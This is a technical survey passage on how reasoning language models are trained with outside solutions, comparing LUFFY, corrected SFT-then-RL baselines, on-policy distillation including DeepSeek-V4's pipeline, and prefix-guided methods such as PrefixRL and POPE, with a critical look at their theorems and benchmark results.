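LUFFY, a method from Yan and colleagues, trains the student on one DeepSeek-R1 trace alongside seven of its own attempts at each problem. The trace's advantage controls how strongly the student imitates it. This advantage falls from 0.875 when all seven of the student's attempts fail to 0.125 when six succeed, so the student imitates the trace less as it learns to solve the problem.

The importance ratio for each token in the outside trace should be the student's probability divided by DeepSeek-R1's, but Yan and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1's probability to 1, which leaves only the student's probability. The two models can split text into tokens differently, which makes their probabilities hard to compare, and many existing datasets record only the text. The shortcut understates the true ratio, most of all for tokens to which DeepSeek-R1 gave a low probability. If it gave a token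 a probability of 0.5, the true ratio would be twice as large.

Used alone, this weighting made the student's entropy collapse. The gradient on a token's logit (the raw score that the model turns into a probability) is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the student's probability for the token. The student therefore learned mainly from outside tokens to which it already assigned a substantial probability, and learned little from the unfamiliar ones that might contain the reasoning it lacked. Accuracy rose quickly at first, then settled at about the level of ordinary on-policy training.

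To fix this, LUFFY replaces the ratio $\pi$ with a shaping function, $f(\pi)=\pi/(\pi+0.1)$. This multiplies the gradient by the function's slope, $0.1/(\pi+0.1)^2$, which is large for unlikely tokens and small for likely ones. The table gives the size of the gradient on the token's logit, before multiplying by the advantage.

| Student's probability for the token | Plain SFT | Ratio only | Ratio with shaping |
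|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

Shaping moves the emphasis to tokens to which the student assigns a low but not negligible probability, and the gradient is largest at a probability of about 0.08. With shaping, entropy stayed higher than in on-policy training and accuracy kept improving. Tokens with a probability near zero still have little effect. At a probability of 0.0001, the gradient is about a thousandth of the SFT gradient.

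Yan and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem for the version without shaping. After $K$ updates, the smallest expected squared gradient so far is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{K}$. A small gradient shows only that training has levelled off, possibly at a poor policy. The constant grows with the square root of the ratio of the largest importance weight to the smallest, so the theorem needs a lower limit on the weights. LUFFY drops clipping for outside text and sets no such limit. If the weights ranged from 1 down to one in a million, the constant would be 1,000 times larger than with equal weights. The proof also treats the weight as independent of the trace. In LUFFY the weight depends on the trace, so the average update may not follow the gradient of the theorem's objective.

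In the June 2025 version of the paper, LUFFY raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to an average of 50.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, 6.4 points above the best earlier reinforcement learning method. On three benchmarks outside mathematics it averaged 57.8%, a lead of 6.2 points. However, the earlier methods had used different training data. LUFFY beat Yan and colleagues' own on-policy run on the same problems by 4.6 points in mathematics but only 0.5 points outside it. Their SFT-then-RL run averaged 48.2% in mathematics and 44.8% outside it, and used more computing time than LUFFY.

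LUFFY and on-policy training were also compared on Llama-3.1-8B, using one set of problems that DeepSeek-R1 could solve within 2,000 tokens and another that it could solve within 4,000. On-policy training worked on the first set, but its reward fell to zero on the second. LUFFY's reward rose steadily on both.

### Other ways to combine imitation and reinforcement

LUFFY treats the outside solution as one more attempt in the group. Other methods keep the ordinary SFT loss and vary when or how strongly they apply it. The table follows the descriptions in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin et al., 2026).

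| Method | When the student imitates outside solutions |
|---|---|
| ReLIFT | In separate SFT phases, on problems it has failed |
| Hybrid Post-Training (HPT) | Whenever all its current attempts at a problem fail; otherwise it uses GRPO |
| SRFT | In every batch, with a weight that depends on entropy |
| CHORD | Through a combined loss, with a changing overall weight and a weight for each token based on uncertainty |

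ReLIFT and HPT use imitation only on problems where reinforcement learning has no signal. SRFT and CHORD apply the imitation and reinforcement losses together, which avoids abrupt switches between them but requires a rule for balancing them. *SRFT* reports a 9.0% improvement over reinforcement learning without demonstrations on five mathematics benchmarks. In HPT's experiments, plain SFT on the outside solutions did at least as well as an off-policy reinforcement loss on them, so importance ratios may not be necessary for this kind of data.

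All four methods can spend much of their effort on routine algebra and wording. Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Off-Policy Reference Tuning with Plan Guidance*, try to pick out the parts of a reference solution that matter. Their method, SORT, leaves GRPO unchanged and stores each problem on which every attempt fails. It then makes a separate update in three steps:

1. The student reads the reference solution and writes a short plan of its main decisions.
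2. The student scores every token of the solution twice, once with only the problem in the prompt and once with the plan added.
3. SORT trains the student to produce the solution without the plan, weighting each token by $\sqrt{p_{\text{base}}\,p_{\text{plan}}}$, the geometric mean of the two probabilities.

Suppose a decisive token has a probability of 0.04 without the plan and 0.64 with it, while a routine token has a probability of 0.9 in both cases. Their weights are 0.16 and 0.9. Each gradient also contains the factor $1-p_{\text{base}}$, which makes it 0.15 for the decisive token and 0.09 for the routine one. If the base probability were the only weight, as in LUFFY before shaping, the gradients would be 0.04 and 0.09, and the routine token would have the larger one.

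Duc and colleagues prove that these weights approach ideal ones as the student's plan approaches a perfect plan. A weak student may write poor plans, and the proof does not show how good they will be. In Duc and colleagues' tests on three models and eight benchmarks, SORT still outperformed GRPO and other methods that use outside guidance, with the largest gains on the weakest model.

### A faulty baseline

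Much of the evidence for mixed training comes from comparisons with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin and colleagues found two software bugs that had weakened the SFT stage in several of these comparisons. To fit a large batch into memory, training software processes it in pieces and adds up the gradients before making an update. When DeepSpeed, a widely used library, ran the optimizer on the CPU, it left the intermediate pieces out of the sum without warning. Several popular training programs inherited this bug. One of them, OpenRLHF, also weighted the losses from different pieces incorrectly. The DeepSpeed bug caused most of the drop in SFT performance.

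The table shows Yan and colleagues' original results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B alongside the corrected ones. Scores are average percentages on the same six mathematics benchmarks and the same three non-mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, original | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| SFT-then-RL, original | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| SFT, corrected | 52.2 | 52.4 |
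| Corrected SFT, then 50 RL steps | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| Corrected SFT, then 500 RL steps | 57.0 | 59.9 |

After the correction, SFT alone beat LUFFY in mathematics, and SFT with reinforcement learning added beat all five mixed methods in the comparison. The 50-step version also needed 45% less computation than LUFFY. The result is less clear outside mathematics, where SRFT and a longer LUFFY run, which Yan and colleagues had reported at 61.8%, both scored higher than the corrected pipeline.

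With Llama-3.1-8B, the corrected pipeline averaged 43.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 21.5% for HPT, the best mixed method, and 14.4% for LUFFY. Three of the five mixed scores, including HPT's, came from the original papers, which used a different prompt format, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 22 points. After SFT, about 60% of Llama's attempts earned a reward at the start of reinforcement learning. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, the share never passed 30% in 500 steps, so the student learned little from most of its own attempts. Limozin and colleagues argue that these failures dilute what the model learns from the outside solutions, whereas a separate SFT stage trains the model on them directly.

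The audit covers only two models and only mathematics, and the exact SFT settings behind ReLIFT and HPT are unknown. It also leaves open whether mixed training would help a student that has already had proper SFT.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that case in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on up to 889,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 until SFT stopped improving, then compared ways to continue training. Ordinary reinforcement learning with *DAPO*'s problem filter gave the best result, raising accuracy from 76.9% to 78.1%, and SRFT did not converge stably. When training started from the base model, LUFFY rapidly reached about 71.5%, but its limit, estimated from a fitted curve, was 72.7%.

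The methods used very different amounts of data. The mixed methods used about 37,000 problems, because preliminary runs on the full dataset had given worse results. The experiment therefore compares how well each method can use a large collection of traces, rather than how the methods perform with equal amounts of data. On a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, SFT on just 1,000 high-quality traces followed by reinforcement learning reached 25.0%, against 8.5% for LUFFY and 12.2% for HPT. With 889,000 traces the score rose to 70.4%, but SFT on those traces alone reached 67.7%, so reinforcement learning added only 2.7 points.

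Ding and colleagues did find one case that favoured mixing. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that Yan and colleagues mainly used, HPT and LUFFY learned faster than ordinary reinforcement learning. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, however, HPT did worse than GRPO.

For the two-stage recipe, they advise continuing SFT until the loss on held-out traces stops falling. Switching to reinforcement learning after a tenth of that computation lowered the projected final score from 84.0% to 80.7%. Continuing SFT far beyond the minimum held-out loss was also harmful, at least on a smaller set of easy problems, because the student then gained little from reinforcement learning. Larger datasets raised the final score most, and harder problems helped when the number of traces was fixed.

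Yan and colleagues had blamed SFT's rigid imitation for poor results outside mathematics, but Ding and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B gained about 30 points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, during SFT on mathematics traces. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalize better than reinforcement learning when its data are carefully mixed and both methods have the same budget for generating traces. It attributes the improvement partly to better coverage of rare solution methods.

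Textbooks and human-written solutions often leave out the thinking that led to each step. One proposal is to have the model write its own reasoning before each passage and reward it for how well this reasoning predicts the passage. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* finds that SFT on a mixture of reasoning datasets is more efficient than this method and ends with higher accuracy, in mathematics and elsewhere.

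### A teacher that scores the student's own text

Even correct SFT trains the student to continue the teacher's text, but in use the student must continue its own, including mistakes that the teacher would never make. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by training on traces that the student writes. At each position in a trace, the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

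The usual objective is the reverse KL divergence between the student's distribution $p$ and the teacher's distribution $q$, given the text $s$ so far:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a\mid s)\log\frac{p(a\mid s)}{q(a\mid s)}.$$

Kang, Galim and colleagues (2026) show in *AsyncOPD* that its gradient is a policy gradient in which each token has an advantage of $\log q-\log p$, where $q$ is the teacher's probability for the token and $p$ is the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is $\log 3=1.10$. If the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher 0.1, the advantage is −1.61.

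Every token therefore gets its own feedback, even if all the student's answers are wrong, and no checker is needed. But the teacher must be able to assign probabilities to the student's text, which rules out fixed human solutions and commercial models that return only text.

Self-distillation uses the same model as teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes a worked solution, while the student's contains only the problem. A human solution can therefore guide training without the student having to reproduce its text. The teacher is only as good as the model is when given the solution, so this approach suits solutions that the model can follow but would not produce on its own.

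Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, weights each token by the teacher's probability instead of the student's. If the teacher gives two approaches a probability of 0.5 each, but the student gives them 0.99 and 0.01, reverse KL is 0.64 and forward KL is 1.61. Forward KL therefore penalizes the student more for neglecting an approach that the teacher uses.

The choice between forward and reverse KL also affects how well training works with old data. Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with a larger Qwen3 teacher. Reverse KL gave higher accuracy when the student's traces were fresh, but its accuracy fell faster as they aged, and forward KL eventually overtook it. The best remedy they tested for reverse KL was to recompute the advantages with the current student and use importance ratios without clipping. Their asynchronous system, which generates, scores and trains at the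 same time, was 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as strictly synchronous training and reached comparable accuracy.

### DeepSeek-V4

On-policy distillation is now used to combine several models as well as to copy a stronger one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline that first trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, each with the standard recipe of SFT followed by GRPO. More than ten of these specialists then act as teachers for a single student, which minimizes a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences on its own traces. This stage entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-V3.2, which trained one model on many kinds of task at once. DeepSeek used the procedure for models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters.

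Many systems estimate the divergence from only the token that the student wrote. DeepSeek found that this made the gradient noisy and training often unstable, so it compares the student's and teacher's full distributions over the vocabulary. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that, as a compromise, some software compares the distributions only on the teacher's most likely tokens.

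Storing a probability for each of more than 100,000 tokens, at every position and for every teacher, would take too much space. DeepSeek instead stores the output of each teacher's last internal layer and reconstructs the probabilities from it when needed. It also sorts the training examples by teacher, so a chip has to hold only one teacher's final prediction layer in memory at a time.

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, distillation avoids most of the performance loss that often comes from merging specialist models' weights or training one model on all their tasks. The paper's description of the method includes no controlled comparison to support this claim.

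### Preparing for reinforcement learning

DeepSeek distils after reinforcement learning, but distillation can also come before it, in place of SFT. *RL Starts before RL* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared three starting points for the same reinforcement learning run, with Qwen3-8B as the student and Qwen3-32B as the teacher. The table shows average scores on eight text benchmarks.

| Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After |
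|---|---|---|
| None | 36.48 | 51.90 |
| SFT on the teacher's correct traces | 37.75 | 47.48 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.02 | 59.18 |

Distillation barely changed the student's score before reinforcement learning but led to a much better score afterwards. It also didn't make more problems solvable at the outset. With 64 attempts per problem, the distilled student solved 80.0% of a set of training problems and the unprepared student solved 80.4%. Distillation differed most clearly from SFT in its effect on entropy. At words that typically mark reasoning, entropy fell from 0.971 to 0.242 after SFT but was 1.048 after distillation. Dong and colleagues suggest that distillation moves the student towards the teacher's methods while leaving alternatives for reinforcement learning to try.

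In this experiment SFT was worse than no preparation, which seems to contradict Limozin and colleagues and Ding and colleagues. The difference may be due to the starting models, because those two groups used base models that had much to learn from the traces, while the standard release of Qwen3-8B has already had reasoning training. Ding and colleagues offer a similar explanation for earlier reports that SFT harms generalization, since those studies used instruction-tuned models.

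Dong and colleagues also compared training the student on its own text with training it on the teacher's text, with the teacher supplying full probability distributions in both cases. Using vision-language models and forward KL, the student's own text led to 64.87% after reinforcement learning, while the teacher's text led to 59.20%. On the student's text, reverse KL scored slightly higher than forward KL before reinforcement learning (60.66% to 60.17%) but lower afterward (63.02% to 64.87%).

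### How far the teacher's ability transfers

A student can match its teacher on the training tasks and still lose ability elsewhere. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three specialist teachers from Qwen3-8B on different mathematics datasets, then distilled each into a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B. The students reached 97% of their teachers' scores on easier benchmarks similar to the training data. On harder competition problems, the students scored 8.56 points below the original model, a smaller drop than their teachers' 11.43 points.

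The definition of "outside the training range" exaggerates this contrast. A benchmark counted as outside if any of the three specialists scored 97% or less of the original model's score on it, so the category included only benchmarks on which at least one specialist had got worse. This objection applies less to a second experiment, which used Qwen3-32B as the teacher. Qwen3-32B generally did better than the student on the hard benchmarks too, but the student still ended 2.96 points below its own starting score on them.

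Wang and colleagues also compare distillation with reinforcement learning on the combined tasks, which *DeepSeek-V4* does not, though on a much smaller scale. Students that learned from two or three specialists lost 11.18 points on the hard benchmarks, while models trained with reinforcement learning on the combined tasks lost 15.73. The distilled students therefore forgot less, but they did not reliably learn to combine skills. After learning from one teacher for programming and another for long documents, the student improved on both skills separately. On programming tasks that involved long documents, it did about as well as before training and worse than either teacher.

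The losses on hard problems disappeared when Wang and colleagues used a more capable teacher together with broader training data. Adding training that preserved the original model's behaviour raised scores on five of eight benchmarks outside the training range, but slightly lowered scores within it.

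## Starting the model partway through a known solution

The model can continue from the opening of a known solution instead of imitating the whole solution. It then trains only on the part it wrote. The opening is off-policy, but every token used for training comes from the current model, so the method needs no importance ratios.

### Learning a solution backwards

Suppose a problem has ten steps with two choices each, and only one sequence of choices earns a reward. A model that chooses at random succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average. If it starts after nine correct steps, it succeeds half the time and soon learns the last choice. It can then start after eight correct steps, where only the ninth choice is still random because it has already learned the tenth. Working back to the beginning takes about 20 attempts on average, if one success is enough to learn a choice.

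The model can start from only some of the steps. If it starts after step eight, then after step four, and then from the beginning, its chance of success is 1 in 4 at the first stage and 1 in 16 at each of the other two. Starting partway through a known solution predates language models that reason. Salimans and Chen used it in 2018 to train an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration.

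In this example the model still has to find the first four choices unaided, which is easy. The opening of a solution to a hard problem may be far too unlikely for a language model to find, so the method is worthwhile only if training the model with the opening provided also improves its answers when it has to start from the beginning.

### PrefixRL

Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, tested the idea with a method called PrefixRL:

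1. For each problem, sample from the starting model until it writes one correct trace.
2. Cut that trace at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and add each opening to the problem statement.
3. Run ordinary reinforcement learning on the three prefixed versions and the original problem, with no gradient from the tokens in the prefix.

They used 1,000 competition problems on which a version of Llama-3.1-8B, already fine-tuned on reasoning traces, had failed all 512 attempts. The problems were extremely hard for the model but not impossible, since further sampling eventually produced a correct trace. The model's accuracy usually stayed near zero until the prefix included the key idea, then jumped, so the traces are cut fairly late.

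Finding the traces takes a lot of compute, but less than it seems. Generating a token takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations for a model with $N$ parameters, and training on it takes about $6N$ more. If a problem needs 1,000 attempts, the search takes as much compute as generating and training on 250 traces, or about 31 groups of eight. Ordinary training would use the rare success for an update or two and then discard it, while PrefixRL reuses prefixes of it throughout the run. Prefixes also leave the model less text to write, and the average batch contained less than half as many generated tokens as in standard training.

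The main baseline was SFT on the same traces followed by reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half the computation, including the initial sampling. Its final accuracy on the original training problems, without prefixes, was more than 45 percentage points higher with Llama and 30 points higher with Qwen3-4B. On AIME 2025, its pass@1 was 12 points higher for the same computation.

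The SFT stage in this comparison used only one trace per problem and left the model with very little entropy, which fell as low as 0.01 during reinforcement learning. Ding and colleagues got much better results from SFT with hundreds of thousands of traces. Setlur and colleagues accept that more traces would help SFT, but point out that sampling them would take more compute. Their result therefore favours PrefixRL when correct solutions are scarce, but doesn't show which method is better when they are plentiful.

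### What the theorems cover

Adding prefixed problems changes the training objective, but Setlur and colleagues prove that a model that is optimal under the new objective doesn't sacrifice performance on the original problems. The proof assumes realizability, which means that every stored trace is correct and that some policy the model can represent generates all of them with probability 1.

That policy earns full reward on every problem, with or without a prefix. Any policy that reaches the highest possible total must therefore do the same, which means it solves all the original problems. The same argument would work for any extra problems that one policy could solve perfectly alongside the originals. The proof doesn't show that training will reach the optimum, or what happens if the model can't represent such a policy.

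A second theorem limits how far the trained policy falls short after $T$ updates with $N$ traces each. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J^\star-J(\bar\pi_T)\le C\left(\sqrt{D/T}+\sqrt{\log(T|\mathcal F|/\delta)\,/\,N}\right).$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward on the original problems, $J^\star$ is its best possible value, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\mu$ is the policy that generates the stored traces, and $\bar\pi_T$ is the average of the policies from all $T$ updates. $D$ is the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0)$, and $C$ is a fixed constant. The second term is the error in estimating the value of each step, where $\mathcal F$ is the set of value functions the algorithm can choose from. The algorithm in the theorem fits a value function, whereas the experiments used a plain policy gradient.

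The first term depends on $D$, the distance from the starting model to the solutions. The theorem assumes a policy $\mu$ that writes one particular trace with certainty, so $D$ is the negative log-probability of that whole trace, or about 527 for 5,000 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each. Setlur and colleagues say that $D$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts needed to find a trace, which gives 6.9 for 1,000 attempts and 13.8 for a million. That would be true if $\mu$ were the starting model restricted to its successes. The guarantee therefore seems much weaker for long traces than logarithmic growth would imply.

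They also prove a worst-case gap between PrefixRL and standard training, using the ten-step puzzle extended to $H$ steps. A method that learns only from its own full attempts has at most an $n/2^H$ chance of getting any reward in $n$ attempts. With 50 steps and a billion attempts, that chance is less than one in a million. PrefixRL doesn't need exponentially many attempts because it can start near the end of a known solution.

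However, the proof assumes that PrefixRL already has the winning sequence, which would take about $2^{50}$ attempts to find by random sampling. SFT on that sequence would also solve the puzzle. The separation therefore shows how valuable a known solution can be, but not that PrefixRL uses it better than other methods do.

### Training only on prefixed problems

The main PrefixRL runs include the original problems, so some of the improvement could come from direct practice on them. In a separate experiment, Setlur and colleagues removed the originals and trained only on prefixes within a certain range of lengths. They observed what they call back-generalization, in which accuracy rose first for prefix lengths near that range, then for shorter prefixes, and eventually on the problems with no prefix.

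The effect appeared more slowly when every prefix was very long, though accuracy without a prefix still rose measurably after 800 steps. When a different model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the prefixes, training Llama only on long ones produced little transfer even after 800 steps. A mixture that included shorter prefixes worked better.

Back-generalization is possible because a neural network uses the same parameters for all texts, so practice on one can change its behaviour on another. A learner that stored a separate rule for each text could not improve this way, because training would never change its rule for the original problem. Shared parameters don't explain why the change in the network's behaviour should be an improvement.

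### POPE

Qu and colleagues proposed POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration) after simpler changes to training failed on their hard problems. POPE uses human solutions instead of the model's own rare successes, so it can help with problems the model has never solved, as long as a human solution is available.

For each problem, the method tests openings of the known solution of increasing length and keeps the shortest one from which the starting model writes at least one correct continuation. If none works, it uses a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. An instruction tells the model to study the partial solution and continue from where it ends. Training uses equal numbers of guided and unguided versions of the hard problems, and optionally includes easier problems.

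Guided training on a mixture that included 256 easier problems raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 48% to about 58%, and its pass@16 from 77% to 83%. Most of that improvement did not come from guidance, since training on the same problems without it gave 57.2% and 82.5%. The table compares guided and unguided training on three mixtures, with the unguided score first. HMMT is another competition, generally harder than AIME.

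| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 (%) | AIME 2025, pass@1 (%) | HMMT 2025, pass@1 (%) | HMMT 2025, pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6 → 15.5 | 49.6 → 53.1 | 31.0 → 37.8 | 63.8 → 67.5 |
| 256 hard + 256 easy | 8.2 → 14.3 | 57.2 → 58.8 | 37.2 → 38.1 | 62.8 → 67.2 |
| 256 hard + 1,000 easy | 2.2 → 14.0 | 61.9 → 62.0 | 37.0 → 40.5 | 60.1 → 70.4 |

Guidance helped most clearly on the hard training problems, where it almost cancelled the damage done by adding easy ones. On AIME, it made little difference once the mixture included easy problems. The gains on HMMT were larger, especially in pass@16, which fits the view that POPE mainly helps with harder problems. The human solutions were much less useful as training targets than as guidance. SFT on their full text lowered pass@1 on AIME 2025 to 33.9%, well below the starting model.

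### Why guided skill might transfer

The simplest explanation for the transfer is stitching. Guided practice teaches the model to finish from certain intermediate points, and it then solves the original problem whenever it reaches one of those points unaided. Stitching doesn't explain how the model reaches those points when it would almost never write the human opening itself.

Qu and colleagues suggest that training with guidance helps a model solve problems without it because reasoning models often restate what they know, check earlier steps and backtrack. A guided trace can therefore return to the early part of the problem in the model's own words, and a correct answer reinforces those passages along with the rest of the trace. Without guidance, the model then only has to reach a passage similar to one it has already practised, rather than reproduce the human text.

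They tested this with a new instruction that told the model not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to the partial solution. If returning to earlier steps matters, this should weaken the transfer. The model did better on the guided problems than with the original instruction, but its pass@32 on the unguided ones was lower, which fits the explanation. In one unguided example, a model trained with the original instruction considered extremal patterns similar to those in the human solution, while a model trained with the new instruction mostly did not.

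The new instruction may have changed more than the amount of backtracking, for example by making guided and unguided answers differ in style. A more direct test would keep the original instruction and exclude the restated passages from the gradient. If transfer were just as strong, the explanation would be wrong. Equally strong transfer in models that never backtrack would also count against it. Some indirect evidence suggests that these models transfer less well. AdaBack, an earlier method for models that write short answers, had to adjust the length of the prefix during training, while POPE works with a fixed one.

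Setlur and colleagues argue that stitching can't be the whole explanation. If training only taught the model to finish from given points, the openings of its unaided answers should stay the same. They trained a model on solution prefixes for a single problem and counted words that indicated the model's strategy. At first, about 90% of its prefixed answers mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which appeared in many of the prefixes. That share fell steadily, while mentions of a theorem by Dirichlet rose from fewer than 2% of answers. The early parts of the model's unaided answers changed in the same way, although the model never trained on those parts.

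The experiment also shows that the model can learn to abandon the strategy in the prefix if that strategy works badly. But the evidence comes from keyword counts on two problems, and keywords are only a rough sign of how a model reasons.

Another experiment used two related problems that both reduce to questions about graphs, one about scheduling games between 30 teams and the other about friendships among 300 people. Training on the team problem alone raised pass@4 on that problem to 18%. When the friendship problem and its solution came first in the prompt, training raised pass@4 to 63% on the team problem and 60% on the friendship problem, which the model had seen only as context. Putting an unrelated geometry problem in the prompt did not produce this benefit.

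The probability of the solution text in the prompt hardly increased, so the model did not memorize it. Setlur and colleagues speculate that different texts can put the model in similar internal states, especially when it backtracks, so a reward in one context also changes its behaviour in another. Qu and colleagues give a similar explanation. Both groups infer that the internal states are similar from the model's outputs rather than measuring them.

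### Other forms of help

Other methods give the model less than the opening of a solution, or give it the opening at a different time. They also differ in which tokens they train on.

| Method | What the model receives | When | What training adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefixRL | Opening of a correct trace from itself or another model | On three-quarters of the training problems | The continuation |
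| POPE | Opening of a human solution | On half the hard problems | The continuation |
| Guide-GRPO | A written hint | After all unaided attempts fail | The model's text, as if there had been no hint |
| MInTRL | Short corrections from a judge | At detected errors, early in training | The whole trace, including the corrections |
| W2SPO | Eight tokens from a weaker model | After the first 50 tokens | The short branch |

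**Hints after failure.** In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to turn human solutions into hints that gave a general direction but not the steps. Their method, Guide-GRPO, first samples traces without the hint and samples with it only if they all fail. It then trains the model to write the guided traces without the hint in the prompt. The importance ratio for each token is its probability without the hint divided by its probability with it. If the hint raises a token's probability from 0.03 to 0.6, the ratio is 0.05.

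Such small ratios made training with PPO clipping diverge after about 50 steps, and removing the clipping stopped this. One likely reason is that when a ratio is far below 1, clipping removes the gradient from wrong traces but not from correct ones.

They also derive the extra improvement that one small update brings to a problem. It is proportional to $p(1-p)^k$ times the average advantage of the guided traces, where $p$ is the unaided success rate and $k$ is the number of unaided attempts. With eight attempts and a fixed advantage, the improvement is largest at a success rate of 1 in 9, where $p(1-p)^k$ is 0.043. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, that factor is only 0.001. Hints should therefore help little at first on the hardest problems, even though those problems receive them most often.

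Guide-GRPO averaged 51.0% on seven mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 49.3% for GRPO. With a 32-billion-parameter model and a longer token limit, the averages were 56.3% and 52.9%. The difference was only 0.3 points when the 7B model used the longer limit.

**Corrections at the point of error.** In *MINTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a judge model reads each trace in chunks while the model being trained writes it. When the judge finds a wrong step, it deletes the text from that step on and writes a correction of at most 64 tokens, and the trained model continues from there. For mathematics, the judge makes up to four reviews per trace, each of a 512-token chunk.

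MInTRL trains on both the corrections and the model's own text, using a squared-error objective like OAPL's. That objective normally measures how far a token's probability has moved from its probability under the current policy. A useful correction may start with a probability near zero, so even a modest final probability would count as a very large change. For weak models, the version that performs better measures corrections against a fixed constant instead. MInTRL also calculates its baseline only from traces without corrections, so the judge's help doesn't raise the baseline.

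With Qwen3-1.7B, MInTRL averaged 35.5% on three mathematics competitions, compared with 26.0% for MENTOR, the best competing method, which also inserts expert guidance. With Qwen3-4B, MInTRL led by only 55.7% to 55.4%. Chen and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best benchmark average from each run, so a difference that small means little. The judge itself scored 43.1%, well above the untrained 1.7B model but below the 4B model trained with ordinary GRPO. This may explain why the judge helped the larger model less.

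MInTRL does not require a stronger outside model. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct acted as its own judge, with extra information in its prompt, MInTRL scored up to 52.3%, compared with 47.3% for GRPO.

In *It Takes 8 Tokens* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the extra text can come from a model that is worse at the task. The method, W2SPO, trains Qwen3-4B-Instruct with short insertions from Gemma-3-4B, which scored 40.7% on the paper's mathematics tests against Qwen's 58.3%. After Qwen writes 50 tokens, the system creates eight branches of eight tokens each, six from Gemma and two from Qwen. Qwen completes each branch several times, and the share of correct answers becomes the branch's reward. Training updates the model only on the branch tokens, the reverse of PrefixRL.

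The insertion works by diverting Qwen from its usual approach. On problems that Qwen had failed in four attempts, eight attempts found a correct answer 18.1% of the time without Gemma's insertions and 23.2% of the time with them. After training, W2SPO scored 64.2%, compared with 62.3% for GRPO with the same number of samples and 61.9% for a version of W2SPO with branches only from Qwen. The variety from the second model seems to matter more than training on short branches, although the 1.9-point lead over GRPO is only about 33 of the 1,763 test problems. Each training step was 3.6 times as fast as with GRPO, mainly because the update covers so few tokens.

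W2SPO makes only a small correction for which model generated a branch. Even if a branch is $e^{30}$ times less likely under Qwen than under Gemma, its weight falls only to 0.55. Wang and colleagues accept this bias so that unlikely branches can still influence the update.

**Other sources of prefixes.** BREAD, a 2025 method from Xuechen Zhang and colleagues, starts new branches from points along an expert's solution. RGPO lets the model retry with a guiding rationale, and Tree-OPO takes its prefixes from a teacher's Monte Carlo tree search. Traces that start at different depths of a tree are harder to compare, because a correct answer means more from a point where 5% of continuations succeed than from one where 80% do. Using one average for all of them would mostly reward easy starting points. PrefixRL avoids this by giving each prefixed problem its own group of traces and baseline.

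### Limits

All the prefix methods need a correct solution to start from. PrefixRL can generate its own, but if each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this takes $1/p$ attempts on average, and no amount of sampling helps if $p$ is zero. Human solutions make this sampling unnecessary, but the model must still be able to understand and continue them. Qu and colleagues expect guidance to fail on problems that require knowledge the model lacks, and suggest that those may need direct training on the solution. MInTRL and W2SPO don't need a complete solution in advance, but they still need a final answer to check against and some attempts that reach it.

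The source of the prefix also matters. Llama learned about as well from Qwen's prefixes as from its own in the main PrefixRL setup, but Qwen gained less from Llama's. Qwen is the stronger model, so its partial solutions probably contain more useful ideas. Finding correct traces from Llama also took more computation.

Too much help can hurt training. A long prefix can leave too little for the model to learn, or even give away the answer (see the section on rewards). MInTRL worked best when the judge wrote about 2–4% of the tokens. When the judge wrote much more than that, the model did worse than with no corrections.

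The model can also come to depend on the help. When Nath and colleagues gave hints on every problem, average accuracy without hints was 41.0%, compared with 49.3% for ordinary GRPO. Giving hints when fewer than a quarter of attempts succeeded worked almost as well as waiting for complete failure, at 50.5%. By contrast, PrefixRL runs that trained only on prefixed problems improved performance without prefixes. This may be because PrefixRL keeps the prefix in the prompt during the update, while Guide-GRPO removes the hint and trains the model to reproduce the hinted reasoning, including steps that may make no sense without the hint.

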